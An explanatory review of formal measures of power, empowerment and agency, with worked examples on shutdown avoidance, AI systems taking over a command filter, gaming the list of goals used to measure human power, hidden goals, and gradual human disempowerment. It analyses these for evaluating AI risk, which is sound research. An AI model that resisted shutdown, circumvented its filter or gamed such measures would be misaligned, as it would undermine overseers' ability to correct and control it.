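Suppose a robot stands at a junction. Going left switches it off for good, and going right lets it choose one of two rooms and stay there. The robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, and there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six, so the robot should go left in those two and right in the other four. With 99 rooms on the right, going right would be optimal for 99% of the assignments.

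The general results rely on symmetry. Suppose we can swap the labels of some states so that everything the agent could do from state s′ becomes something it could do from state s. Then s offers a copy of the options in s′, and possibly more. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any bounded distribution of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards to states give s more POWER than s′ as give it less.

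The conditions for choices between actions are stricter. If the future after one action contains a copy of the future after another, the first action is optimal at least as often, provided the agent can't reach either set of states any other way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such exact copies are hard to find. When only the long-run average matters, as at the junction, we need only compare the patterns of state visits that the agent could keep up forever. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the other or with the remaining patterns worth choosing, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

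An agent that is switched off is stuck in one state, while an agent that stays on can usually settle in any of several, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. In Turner and colleagues' example of the video game Pac-Man, not dying immediately is optimal under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

These results apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observed worlds, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also count every reassignment of rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. A designer who wants a robot to accept shutdown might pick one of the two assignments in six that favour it, though Turner and colleagues warn that this may be hard. The action that leads to the most POWER is also not always the one that is most often optimal, because it may require a detour that is worthwhile for only a few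 goals. The theorems therefore support the idea of instrumental convergence from the opening section, but we can't infer from them how likely a particular AI system is to resist shutdown.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure the power of people rather than AI systems, and they allow for mistakes. Here a goal g is a set of states, such as all those in which the kitchen is clean. The person's capability C(s,g) is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if they would never attain it. Otherwise, it is γ times their average capability at the next step. This makes it their probability of success, discounted for delay. *Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

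I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

A person who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta), applied to the probability of attaining each goal, determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, then count the same as one certain goal, since 4 × 0.5² = 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. For instance, adding an unattainable goal must change nothing, a person's power in two unconnected situations must add up, and power must increase if capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Apart from the choice of unit, the full list determines the formula except for ζ, which must be greater than 1. Their requirements for C(s,g) allow many formulas, so they chose the simplest.

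The effect of mistakes is clearest with a long menu. Suppose each button leads to a different result, and a person is ten times as likely to press the button they want as any particular other button. The goals are the results, and ζ is 2:

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.73 bits | 1 bit |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 bits | 3.17 bits |
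| 100 | 9% | −0.25 bits | 6.64 bits |

Individual power is highest with nine buttons, while empowerment keeps rising as more are added because it is calculated as if the person could use them perfectly. Individual power seems to better describe the situation of a user of an AI assistant who has to find one option among hundreds. For an AI system that rarely presses the wrong button, the difference between the two measures mostly disappears.

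Randomness also affects empowerment and individual power differently. The two-way switch that fails 10% of the time gives its user 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the two goals are "lamp on" and "lamp off", a person who uses the switch correctly attains either one 90% of the time. Their individual power is then 0.70 bits with ζ = 2 and 0.85 bits with ζ = 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that with ζ = 1, individual power is never below empowerment when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice and each possible result is a goal.

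### The chain from attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through *goal revelation*. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals, and an observer watches what happens without knowing which one. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal G and the trajectory ξ (the series of states), which is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal. It can't exceed log₂ N, and it is zero if the person acts the same way whatever their goal is.

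Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment

B is a lower bound computed from individual power. The next two quantities are goal revelation and the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory. Empowerment here means the closed-loop version over the full trajectory.

The inequality on the right holds because empowerment is a maximum over all policies, so the person's actual behaviour, averaged over their possible goals, can't produce more directed information than that maximum.

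The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so an observer can't learn more about the goal from the trajectory than the information the actions pass on to it. The difference between the two quantities is the part of the person's influence that is unrelated to the goal, such as the effect of hesitating or acting at random.

The inequality on the left relies on a simple way of guessing. The observer checks which goal the trajectory satisfied and assumes that the person wanted that one. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and an observer who usually guesses right can't have much uncertainty left. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a formula:

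B = log₂ N − H₂(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

Here e = 1 − 2^I(s)/N is an upper limit on the observer's error rate, and H₂ is the coin entropy from the opening section. If e is higher than the error rate of random guessing, B is zero. For example, if a person has four possible goals and would attain each 90% of the time, then with ζ = 1 and no discounting, e is 0.1 and the observer learns at least 1.37 of the 2 bits.

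The floor holds only if no trajectory satisfies two goals and no goal is already satisfied at the start. Heitzig and Potham reverse the second condition and require every state to satisfy some goal, which keeps individual power from being negative. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor for overlapping goals, which an analyst can compute from interaction logs (see "Danger measured as influence that people lose").

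Individual power itself is not in the chain and can exceed empowerment. For the unreliable switch, all four quantities in the chain are 0.53 bits, but individual power is 0.85 bits with the same settings.

The chain also shows why an agent's goals may remain hidden from observers even if it pursues them perfectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, nobody can learn more than one bit about the goal by watching. An AI system might start by collecting money whichever of a hundred goals it had, so this behaviour would reveal little about what the money was for. A later section covers the problem of inferring an agent's goal.

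### A switchboard that serves no goal

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can attain any of their goals. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and a board with seven switches. The person wants to enter one of the rooms and has three steps. A robot can either keep the doors shut and the switches working, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

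When the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each of the three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. When the doors are open, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay out of all of them, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining any given goal |
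|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would keep the doors shut. With more switches and more time, its preference for the useless board grows without limit. The result also holds if we count only final states instead of whole trajectories, since the person can reach 64 patterns of switches (6 bits) but only five positions with the doors open (2.32 bits).

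This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI system to maximise people's empowerment. It is less clearly a problem for an evaluator measuring an AI system's influence, since the switches are worthless only for the four listed goals. If the board controlled a power station, the evaluator would want to know about those 9 bits even if nobody had thought to list a goal involving the station.

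### An interface that swaps the goals

Goal revelation can also be high when people never get what they want. Suppose a person has two possible goals. In 90% of cases, the interface delivers the one they pursue, and otherwise it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal in 90% of cases and learns nothing in the rest, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now suppose someone rewires the interface so that pursuing each goal produces the outcome that pursuing the other used to produce. The observer can still tell the goals apart just as well, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never attains their goal. The floor B falls from 0.53 bits to zero, and individual power falls to minus infinity.

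The calculation assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Someone who noticed the swap could ask for the opposite of what they wanted and again succeed 90% of the time. The swap doesn't change empowerment, because the same results are still available. In this case, individual power describes what a person achieves while unaware of the swap, and empowerment describes what they could achieve once they had figured it out. For an AI system that can experiment with an interface, empowerment may be the more relevant measure.

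### How often the measures agree

Because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built these examples to make the measures differ, they also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated states, 50 in each of 1,000 small worlds. In each state, a person chose once among eight actions. Each action had its own random probabilities of producing five results. The five results were also the five possible goals, and the person always picked the action most likely to produce the result they wanted.

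Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which goal revelation made up 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Average individual power was more than twice as high, at 1.228 bits. Within each world, the researchers ranked the 50 states by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Worlds where both have the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
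| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | Not reported |

In these worlds, the floor always ranks states in the same order as individual power, so 0.58 is also the correlation between empowerment and individual power.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken the agreement on the best state to a coin flip. This somewhat understates the agreement, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. Disagreements were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

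However, the set-up favours agreement, as they acknowledge. Every result is a goal, so there is nothing like the switchboard for empowerment to count, and nobody has swapped any results. Adding either feature could reduce the relevant agreement to zero. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the worlds grew, from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. It could be much lower in the real world, where there are far more results than anyone has goals.

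### Adapting to a reward learned later

Supporters of empowerment have long hoped that an agent with high empowerment would be well placed for whatever task came next. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a version of this for worlds with finitely many states. An agent first learns a set of skills from a starting state without knowing the reward, then learns the reward and picks its best skill. The average reward this skill earns measures how well the agent can adapt.

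The theorem assumes that each state's reward comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The average reward of the best skill is then at least about 0.34 for each bit of mutual information between skill and later state. The skills that achieve the agent's potential empowerment therefore guarantee it some ability to adapt.

This is a lower limit, so a state with more empowerment can still be worse for adapting. Suppose a world has five end states. From one starting state, the agent can reach either of two of them with certainty. From another, it can aim for any of the other three, but it reaches its target 80% of the time and lands in each of the remaining two 10% of the time.

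| Start | Empowerment | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain targets | 1 bit | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| Three targets, 80% reliable | 0.66 bits | 0.23 | 1.32 |

*The Geometry of Empowerment* has a similar example, in which the agent hits the three uncertain targets about 77% of the time, but their rewards vary more than those of the two certain targets. If both starts had the same rewards, the two certain targets would be slightly ahead at that hit rate, so the reversal can occur but depends on the exact numbers.

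The guarantee fails in continuous worlds. Suppose a dial can set a room to a million distinguishable temperatures between 20.00 and 20.01 degrees, which gives about 20 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most one unit per degree, the best setting is at most 0.01 units better than the worst. The paper proves that empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit of choosing among the skills is arbitrarily small. The theorem for finite worlds avoids this problem only because it gives neighbouring states unrelated rewards, whereas real goals rarely depend on the difference between 20.003 and 20.004 degrees.

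The guarantee can also fail in finite worlds if some differences between states matter more than others. Suppose ten buttons lead to ten rooms, but the reward is always the same in all ten. The agent has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of empowerment but gains nothing by choosing. The guaranteed reward shrinks in proportion to the spread of rewards in the direction where they vary least, which is zero in this example. The switchboard has the same problem, because the person controls many things that don't affect any of their goals.

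### Whether averaging over goals is neutral

An average over many goals depends on which goals someone chooses and how they weight them, so it may be less impartial than it looks. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state satisfy at least one goal on the list. Different lists that meet this weak condition can lead to opposite conclusions.

Individual power depends heavily on which goals are on the list, as the switchboard example shows. If the list contains only the four rooms, the doors give the person 2 bits of individual power and the switches give none. Suppose we add a goal for each of the 128 patterns the switches can show, so that the list also covers the hub. If the person makes no mistakes and we ignore delay, they can now attain 64 goals with the switches, which is 6 bits. With the doors open, they can attain only the four rooms and the pattern already on the board, which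 is 2.32 bits. The robot that maximises individual power would then also keep the doors shut.

Those values, 6 and 2.32 bits, equal the empowerment over final states from earlier in the section, because in a deterministic world where every final state is a goal, both measures are the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Individual power avoids the switchboard's defect only when someone has left the unimportant outcomes off the list of goals. The choice of goals adds information about what matters that empowerment lacks, but this information is only as good as the judgement of whoever made the list.

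POWER also depends on the model's level of detail. Suppose a robot can go to a garage or a garden and stay there. With independent random rewards, its POWER is 2/3. If the model treats nine flower beds in the garden as separate states, its POWER is 10/11, although the garden is the same. *The Geometry of Empowerment* partly corrects for this by giving finer states more variable rewards, but the correction is exact only if the agent has no control over which part of a state it ends up in. Empowerment would similarly rise from 1 bit to 3.32 bits in this example.

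A further risk arises if an AI system must maximise the measure and can influence the list of goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same kind of objective, warns that training could give a system a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world. Heitzig and Potham extend the warning to convenient sets of goals. For example, a system could leave out the goals that it makes hard to attain, which would make the people it serves seem powerful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that a system could game the choice of its goals.

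Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could weight the goals by how likely people are to hold them and update the weights as it learns. This would stop dozens of goals about switch patterns from outweighing four goals about rooms. It would also move the measure towards inferring what people want, which goal-averaging was meant to avoid. Any particular weights are even harder to justify for an AI system whose goals nobody knows. An evaluator could compute the measure for several very different lists of goals and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the ranking reflects the choice of goals at least as much as the system's position in the world.

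## Where the entity ends and which outcomes count

Anyone using a goal-free measure still has to decide what the entity is, which variables are its actions, which outcomes to look at and how finely to describe them. A grid-world example comes with these decisions already made. For a real system, people can reasonably disagree about them, and each decision can change the result by several bits.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from the physicist Niels Bohr about a person holding a stick. The stick could be part of the person or of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. AI systems have the same problem. Suppose a model can send a server any one of four commands or none, and each of the five options has a different result. A filter between the model and the server blocks two of the commands.

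If the entity is the model alone, a blocked command has the same result as no command, which leaves three results and a capacity of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the entity is the model together with the filter, its actions are the filter's outputs, and under the free choice assumption it can pick any of the five options. The capacity is then log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The lower value describes what the model can do while the filter works, and the higher one what it could do if it took over the filter.

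### A thermostat with three capacities

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Its capacity depends on where we draw the boundary and what we regard as free:

| Entity | Action | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A person using the thermostat | Choosing one of 11 settings, from 15 to 25 degrees | 3.46 bits |
| The thermostat's switch, regarded as free | Turning the heater on or off for the next hour | 1 bit |
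| The thermostat with its rule and setting fixed | The one response that the rule gives at the present temperature | 0 bits |

Potential empowerment corresponds to the middle row, because the calculation replaces the thermostat's rule with a free choice. Someone who hacked the thermostat would have that 1 bit of control, but the thermostat as built always follows its rule.

### A hurricane, a virus and a market

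A hurricane can destroy thousands of houses, but it is hard to say what its actions would be. Nothing in the storm selects its path, which follows from the winds, the sea temperature and the storm's own state. With those fixed, the hurricane has one possible "action", and a channel with one input has a capacity of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If something in the storm could select among four paths that would each flood a different town, the channel from path to flooded town would have a capacity of 2 bits.

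Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, distinguishes persisting as an object from making a difference through choice. The preprint uses small simulated worlds to check two cases where something else could be mistaken for control. A system with only one action has zero empowerment at every horizon. A system that follows an outside schedule appears to have 1 bit of empowerment if the analyst mistakes the schedule for the system's choice, but it has 0 bits under the correct model. An analyst who treats a hurricane's path as its action makes the same mistake.

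A hurricane has effects but no control over them. We could measure the effects by comparing the world with and without the storm, but the channel from "storm or no storm" to the outcome has a capacity of at most 1 bit, however much damage the storm does. That bit would measure the control of someone who could decide whether the storm occurs. Similarly, a program that can only delete files may have zero capacity once released and still do enormous damage.

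A virus particle also has no options, since chemistry determines whether it enters a cell. Mutations make the species more varied. If there were four variants that each spread in a different age group, a laboratory that could choose among them would have 2 bits of control over who falls ill. The virus itself would have none, because mutations are random. Over many generations, though, natural selection favours variants that spread, so the lineage responds to the consequences of its traits.

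A market has many inputs, but they belong to different people. The price results from the traders' orders, though it looks like the market's action. If we instead treat the full set of orders as the action, the capacity has a definite value, and it measures what the traders could do if someone coordinated them all.

For example, suppose two traders each decide whether to buy one share, and each purchase raises the price by one step. Someone who controlled both could make rises of zero, one and two steps equally likely, for a capacity of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Traders who choose independently can achieve at most 1.5 bits, which they reach when each buys half the time. A rise of one step is then twice as likely as either of the other results.

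### Testing for agents by changing the consequences

The argument about the hurricane seems to apply to language models too. A model's next word follows from its weights, its input and perhaps a random number, so a strict analyst could say that it has only one possible action. We need some other reason to treat the model's outputs as choices.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

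Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips to the opposite side 25% of the time, and there is cheese on the right 90% of the time. The causal graph includes the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. It also includes a *mechanism variable* for each of these, which represents the rule that produces it, such as the slip rate. The test has three main steps:

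1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left and the mouse starts going left, then its choice responds to its consequences.
2. Cut the choice off from its effects. If the mouse then stops responding to such changes, it had been adapting because of those effects, which makes the choice a decision.
3. Cut the link from position to cheese. If the mouse no longer responds to the slip rate, position was only a means to the cheese.

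We can't make these distinctions with empowerment alone. The channel from the mouse's choice to its position has a capacity of 0.19 bits. A wooden mouse on wheels would have the same capacity on the same ice if we treated its direction as free.

According to Kenton and colleagues, an installed thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues also count a reinforcement learning system's training process as part of the agent, but generally not the frozen policy that results. By the same reasoning, a virus lineage together with natural selection might pass, while a single particle would not. A language-model agent could pass even with frozen weights if it changes its plan after reading that a command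 now does something else.

This method is guaranteed to find the right agents only under strong assumptions. For instance, researchers must be able to change every mechanism, and the agents must respond optimally each time. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which one part acts and another predicts the reward. Their method finds two agents when the graph includes all the variables, but only one in a coarser graph of the same system.

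*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but none in essentially the same model without them. It proposes a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no answer. Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, commented under a forum post by zac_kenton that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

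Other researchers start without an agent and look for entities among the patterns in a larger process. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) shows that the usual loop between an agent's actions and its sensor readings already contains a specific choice of entities. The paper connects action with the uncertainty that remains about an entity's next state once we know its present surroundings. By this standard even a hurricane might act, since two storms in identical surroundings can develop differently if they differ inside. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) finds that what counts as an entity's perception can depend on which alternative we compare the entity with.

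### Outcomes that the entity never sees

Klyubin and colleagues restricted the outcomes to what the entity itself senses. Their example is a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain spike. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know you have this control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment. They deliberately ignored the control an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view" because they wanted a quantity that could guide the agent's own behaviour. It therefore had to depend only on the agent's sensors and actions.

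Counting only the outcomes an AI system can sense can be badly misleading when judging its effects on other people. For example, a system might be able to send a newspaper any of eight messages, each leading to a different story, but afterwards see only the word "sent". Its empowerment over its own sensor is zero, while its empowerment over the next day's news is 3 bits.

The restriction can also make a harmless system look powerful. A system that can write itself any 1,000-bit note and read it later has 1,000 bits of empowerment over its own sensor, even if the note affects nothing else. Both errors could occur in the language-model experiments of Song and colleagues, because their outcome variable was the text the agent saw later. If an agent emailed a stranger and never received a reply, the measure would not count anything the stranger did because of the email.

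Klyubin and colleagues point out that any function of the variables downstream of the actions can replace the sensor reading. An evaluator could therefore use the state of the world, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do with their full trajectories. This would include the newspaper story, but also the note, the heat from the computer's processor and the exact time of every log entry. In practice, the evaluator has to pick the outcomes that matter, such as who can log in to which systems, who controls the money and whether people can still switch the system off. A later section covers the further step of weighting these outcomes by how harmful they are.

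### How finely to describe the outcome

Suppose an AI system can turn each of ten servers on or off. Its capacity depends on how much detail the outcome variable includes:

| Outcome variable | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Which servers are running | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| How many servers are running | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Whether any server is running | 2 | 1 bit |

Describing outcomes more coarsely can never increase empowerment. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) notes that empowerment obeys the *data processing inequality*, the rule that anything we calculate from an outcome carries no more information about the actions than the outcome itself does.

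But coarser descriptions can change which of two systems has more influence. Suppose one system can arrange a company's files in 1,024 ways but can't interrupt its service, and another can only shut the service down. If the outcome is the full state of the company's computers, the first system has 10 bits of influence and the second has 1. If the outcome is whether customers can use the service, the first has 0 bits and the second still has 1. An evaluator who recorded as much detail as possible would therefore rank the first system far above the one that can shut down the service.

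The description of the actions matters less in one respect, because duplicate actions add nothing to the capacity. A language-model agent gains no empowerment from having a thousand ways to express the same command. But leaving out an action with a distinct effect can lower the capacity.

Tsiokos excludes sequences of actions that require more resources than the system starts with. He acknowledges that this can give the wrong value if the system gains resources as it acts. For example, if an AI agent starts with $100 and can earn more, the calculation would leave out what it could buy with its earnings.

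### Copies acting together

When many copies of one AI model work together, an evaluator could measure each copy or the whole group. Adding up the separate capacities doesn't give the capacity of the group. Take two copies that each have a button to a door, which opens only if both press at once. Together, they can choose whether it opens, so they have 1 bit. What each has separately depends on what we assume about the other:

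| What the other copy does | Each copy separately | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Presses half the time, at random | 0.32 bits | 0.64 bits | 1 bit |
| Always presses | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

In the first row, an evaluator who tested one copy while the other was idle would conclude that neither had any influence over the door. In the last row, the sum counts the same door twice.

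The gap between the individual and the group can be much larger in a vote. If 101 copies decide a yes-or-no question by majority, and all but one vote at random, the remaining copy has about 0.0046 bits of empowerment. Adding up this individual empowerment for all 101 copies gives about 0.46 bits, but a coordinated group has 1 bit.

Copies of one model may coordinate easily, because the same weights and the same input tend to produce the same choice. Making the same choice is enough to win a vote, but it can reduce the group's influence in other situations. If two copies each open one of four doors in their own building, there are 16 possible results, or 4 bits, but only four results, or 2 bits, if they always make the same choice. The group's capacity therefore depends on whether the copies can take different roles.

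In information theory, the standard model of several senders with one receiver is the *multiple access channel*. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) explains that the senders' largest total rate may be interpreted as the capacity of a single channel from all of them combined. This model fits the examples of the door and the vote, where everyone influences the same outcome. But the analyst still has to specify how far the senders can coordinate their choices, as the example of the two traders showed.

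In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent tries to control only its own future state, and the other agents' actions count as noise. Each agent in turn chooses the distribution of actions that maximises its empowerment given the others' current distributions, and this repeats until no agent can increase its empowerment by changing its distribution.

The paper tests this on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, where each agent applies a turning force to its own pendulum. If both agents maximise their own empowerment and one is much stronger, the stronger agent tends to hold its pendulum upright and restrict the other agent. Agents of similar strength can both reach the upright position, but each generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would.

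In a simulated flock of 125 agents, each agent's outcome variable is its own direction of travel. When the agents follow the usual rule of aligning with their neighbours, their average empowerment falls steadily. When each maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams that move in opposite directions. In an earlier study by Charlesworth and Turner, agents instead kept as many different future views open as they could, and they flew together in alignment. According to the paper, this contrast suggests that the choice of sensor matters.

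An aligned flock could still have a great deal of influence as a group, but the method doesn't define a capacity for the whole flock. If it were applied to AI copies that all follow a common plan, it could assign each copy little control over its own course, even if the plan gave the group a lot of control over everyone else.

A group can also have less capacity than each of its members. *Learning to Choose* (2026) treats a chain of AI agents as one entity and defines its "system empowerment". If one agent misreads what another passes on, the initial choice has less effect on the result. For instance, if two agents in a row each reverse a yes-or-no instruction 10% of the time, each step has a capacity of 0.53 bits, but the chain has a capacity of only 0.32 bits.

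Kenton and colleagues' method could help an evaluator decide when to treat several copies as one entity. It groups decisions by the goals they respond to, so it merges a human and a robot with the same goal into a single agent. They regard this as an error to fix in future work, but merging may be correct if the evaluator is worried about hundreds of copies pursuing one objective.

### Whether empowerment assumes an agent

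Abel and colleagues list four conditions for agency. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball might count as acting, unless we trace the movement back to the ball and its operator. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames to later work.

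Potential empowerment requires no choices about goals or adaptation, but someone must still choose which part of the world to treat as the entity and which inputs to treat as its free actions. The measure can still be useful even though it depends on these choices. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can compare the speeds of two cars as long as we use the same frame for both.

The entity doesn't have to be an agent in any ordinary sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calculates the empowerment of single sites in a lattice of atoms that can each point one of two ways. The value is 1 bit in some situations and zero in others, although an atom doesn't choose anything. *Active Inference* uses empowerment to grade how much agency a system has, but it separately requires the system to act on beliefs and desires, which an atom would not do.

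Potential empowerment is probably best described as a measure of what anything in control of certain inputs could do. An administrator account has the same capacity whether an engineer, a thief or an AI system holds the password. The measure is therefore useful for deciding which permissions are too dangerous to hand out, even when it is unclear whether the recipient is an agent. It doesn't measure whether the recipient would select among the options or follow a single course, as a hurricane does.

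Kenton and colleagues' idea of adaptation could answer that question without a full account of the system's goals. An evaluator could change what some commands do, tell the system about the change and see whether its behaviour shifts. If it does, the system is responding to consequences, even if nobody knows which ones it is pursuing. The evaluator learns less if the behaviour stays the same, because the change may not have affected what the system was pursuing.

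## Danger measured as influence that people lose

An evaluator who can't decide where an AI system begins and ends can instead measure how much influence the people around it have. A loss of that influence is a warning sign whatever the system's goals, even if it is doubtful that the system is an agent. The calculation also needs less information about the system, because the evaluator treats its present behaviour as part of people's surroundings, as with the robot that keeps a door shut, and works out what people could still bring about.

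### Losing control in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for watching people's influence, which is that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seeking power. People now steer economies, cultures and states partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

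If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to hand it over, and people will lose the leverage that came from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Fixing the problem in one area may make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to rely on a state that no longer needs their work or their taxes.

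This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, not on a measured trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for some essential work, people would keep some leverage.

Small transfers of control are hard to notice because each one costs so little. As an illustration, suppose that a town's yes-or-no decision passes through a series of automated offices, each of which reverses it by mistake 1% of the time:

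| Automated offices | Chance that the result matches the decision | The town's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 10 | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| 50 | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| 100 | 57% | 0.01 bits |

An audit of any single office would find it 99% accurate. Small losses add up whether they come from independent mistakes or from incentives that push many institutions in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the incentives.

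Measuring one person at a time can also hide the loss. A single voter can have almost no influence even though the whole group has 1 bit, as with the 101 voting copies in the previous section. If officials began to ignore the vote, the group would lose that whole bit, but the measurement for each voter would barely change.

For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as AI systems' share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, which indicates whether people can still understand it. These indicators are easier to measure than channel capacity but harder to interpret, because an AI system might make most of a company's decisions exactly as the company's owners would wish. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from displaced influence as an open research question.

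*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes low influence at one moment from the probability that people will lose their influence for good. A measure of present influence would rank a patient under anaesthetic, who has almost no influence but will soon regain it, as worse off than a population with full voting rights that may be about to hand its army to a system it can never recall.

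### The satisfaction floor

For the users of a particular AI system, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a measure that an analyst can calculate from interaction logs. The *satisfaction floor* is a lower limit on goal revelation, the information that events carry about which goal a person was pursuing. It is therefore also a lower limit on the person's empowerment:

Floor = P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

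The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success rates, p and q. The first, p, is how often people attain the goal they pursue, and q is how often they would attain it by chance. To get q, the analyst counts how many goals on a list each interaction satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them, then divides the average count by the number of goals on the list.

For example, suppose that an assistant can produce any of four reports and produces exactly one in each interaction. Then q is 25%. If people get the report they want 90% of the time, the floor is:

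0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.75) ≈ 1.66 − 0.29 = 1.37 bits

| Success rate, with chance at 25% | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 0.42 bits |

The lower bound rises again when the success rate falls below 25%, because consistent failure is also informative. Someone monitoring a system therefore has to check that success is above chance before treating a positive value as a good sign.

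The floor measures influence rather than satisfaction. If the assistant sends all four reports every time, everyone gets what they want, but chance is also 100%, so the floor is zero. Zero is correct because nobody's request made any difference. The floor would also be zero for an automated economy that made everyone rich while ignoring their choices, one of the outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

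The calculation requires logs divided into periods in which the person pursues a single goal, along with records of which listed goals came true and which goal the person was actually pursuing. The last is probably the hardest to get, because what people type is often only a rough guide to what they want. The amount of data is less of a problem. With 400 periods, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which changes the floor by only about 0.07 bits.

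The theorem also assumes that all the goals are equally likely, and the answer can be badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose that 90% of people want the sales report, and the assistant always sends it without reading the request. The success rate is 90% and each interaction satisfies one goal in four, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1.37 bits, even though people have no influence. The analyst must first reweight the logs so that each goal counts equally, which lowers the success rate to 25% and the bound to zero.

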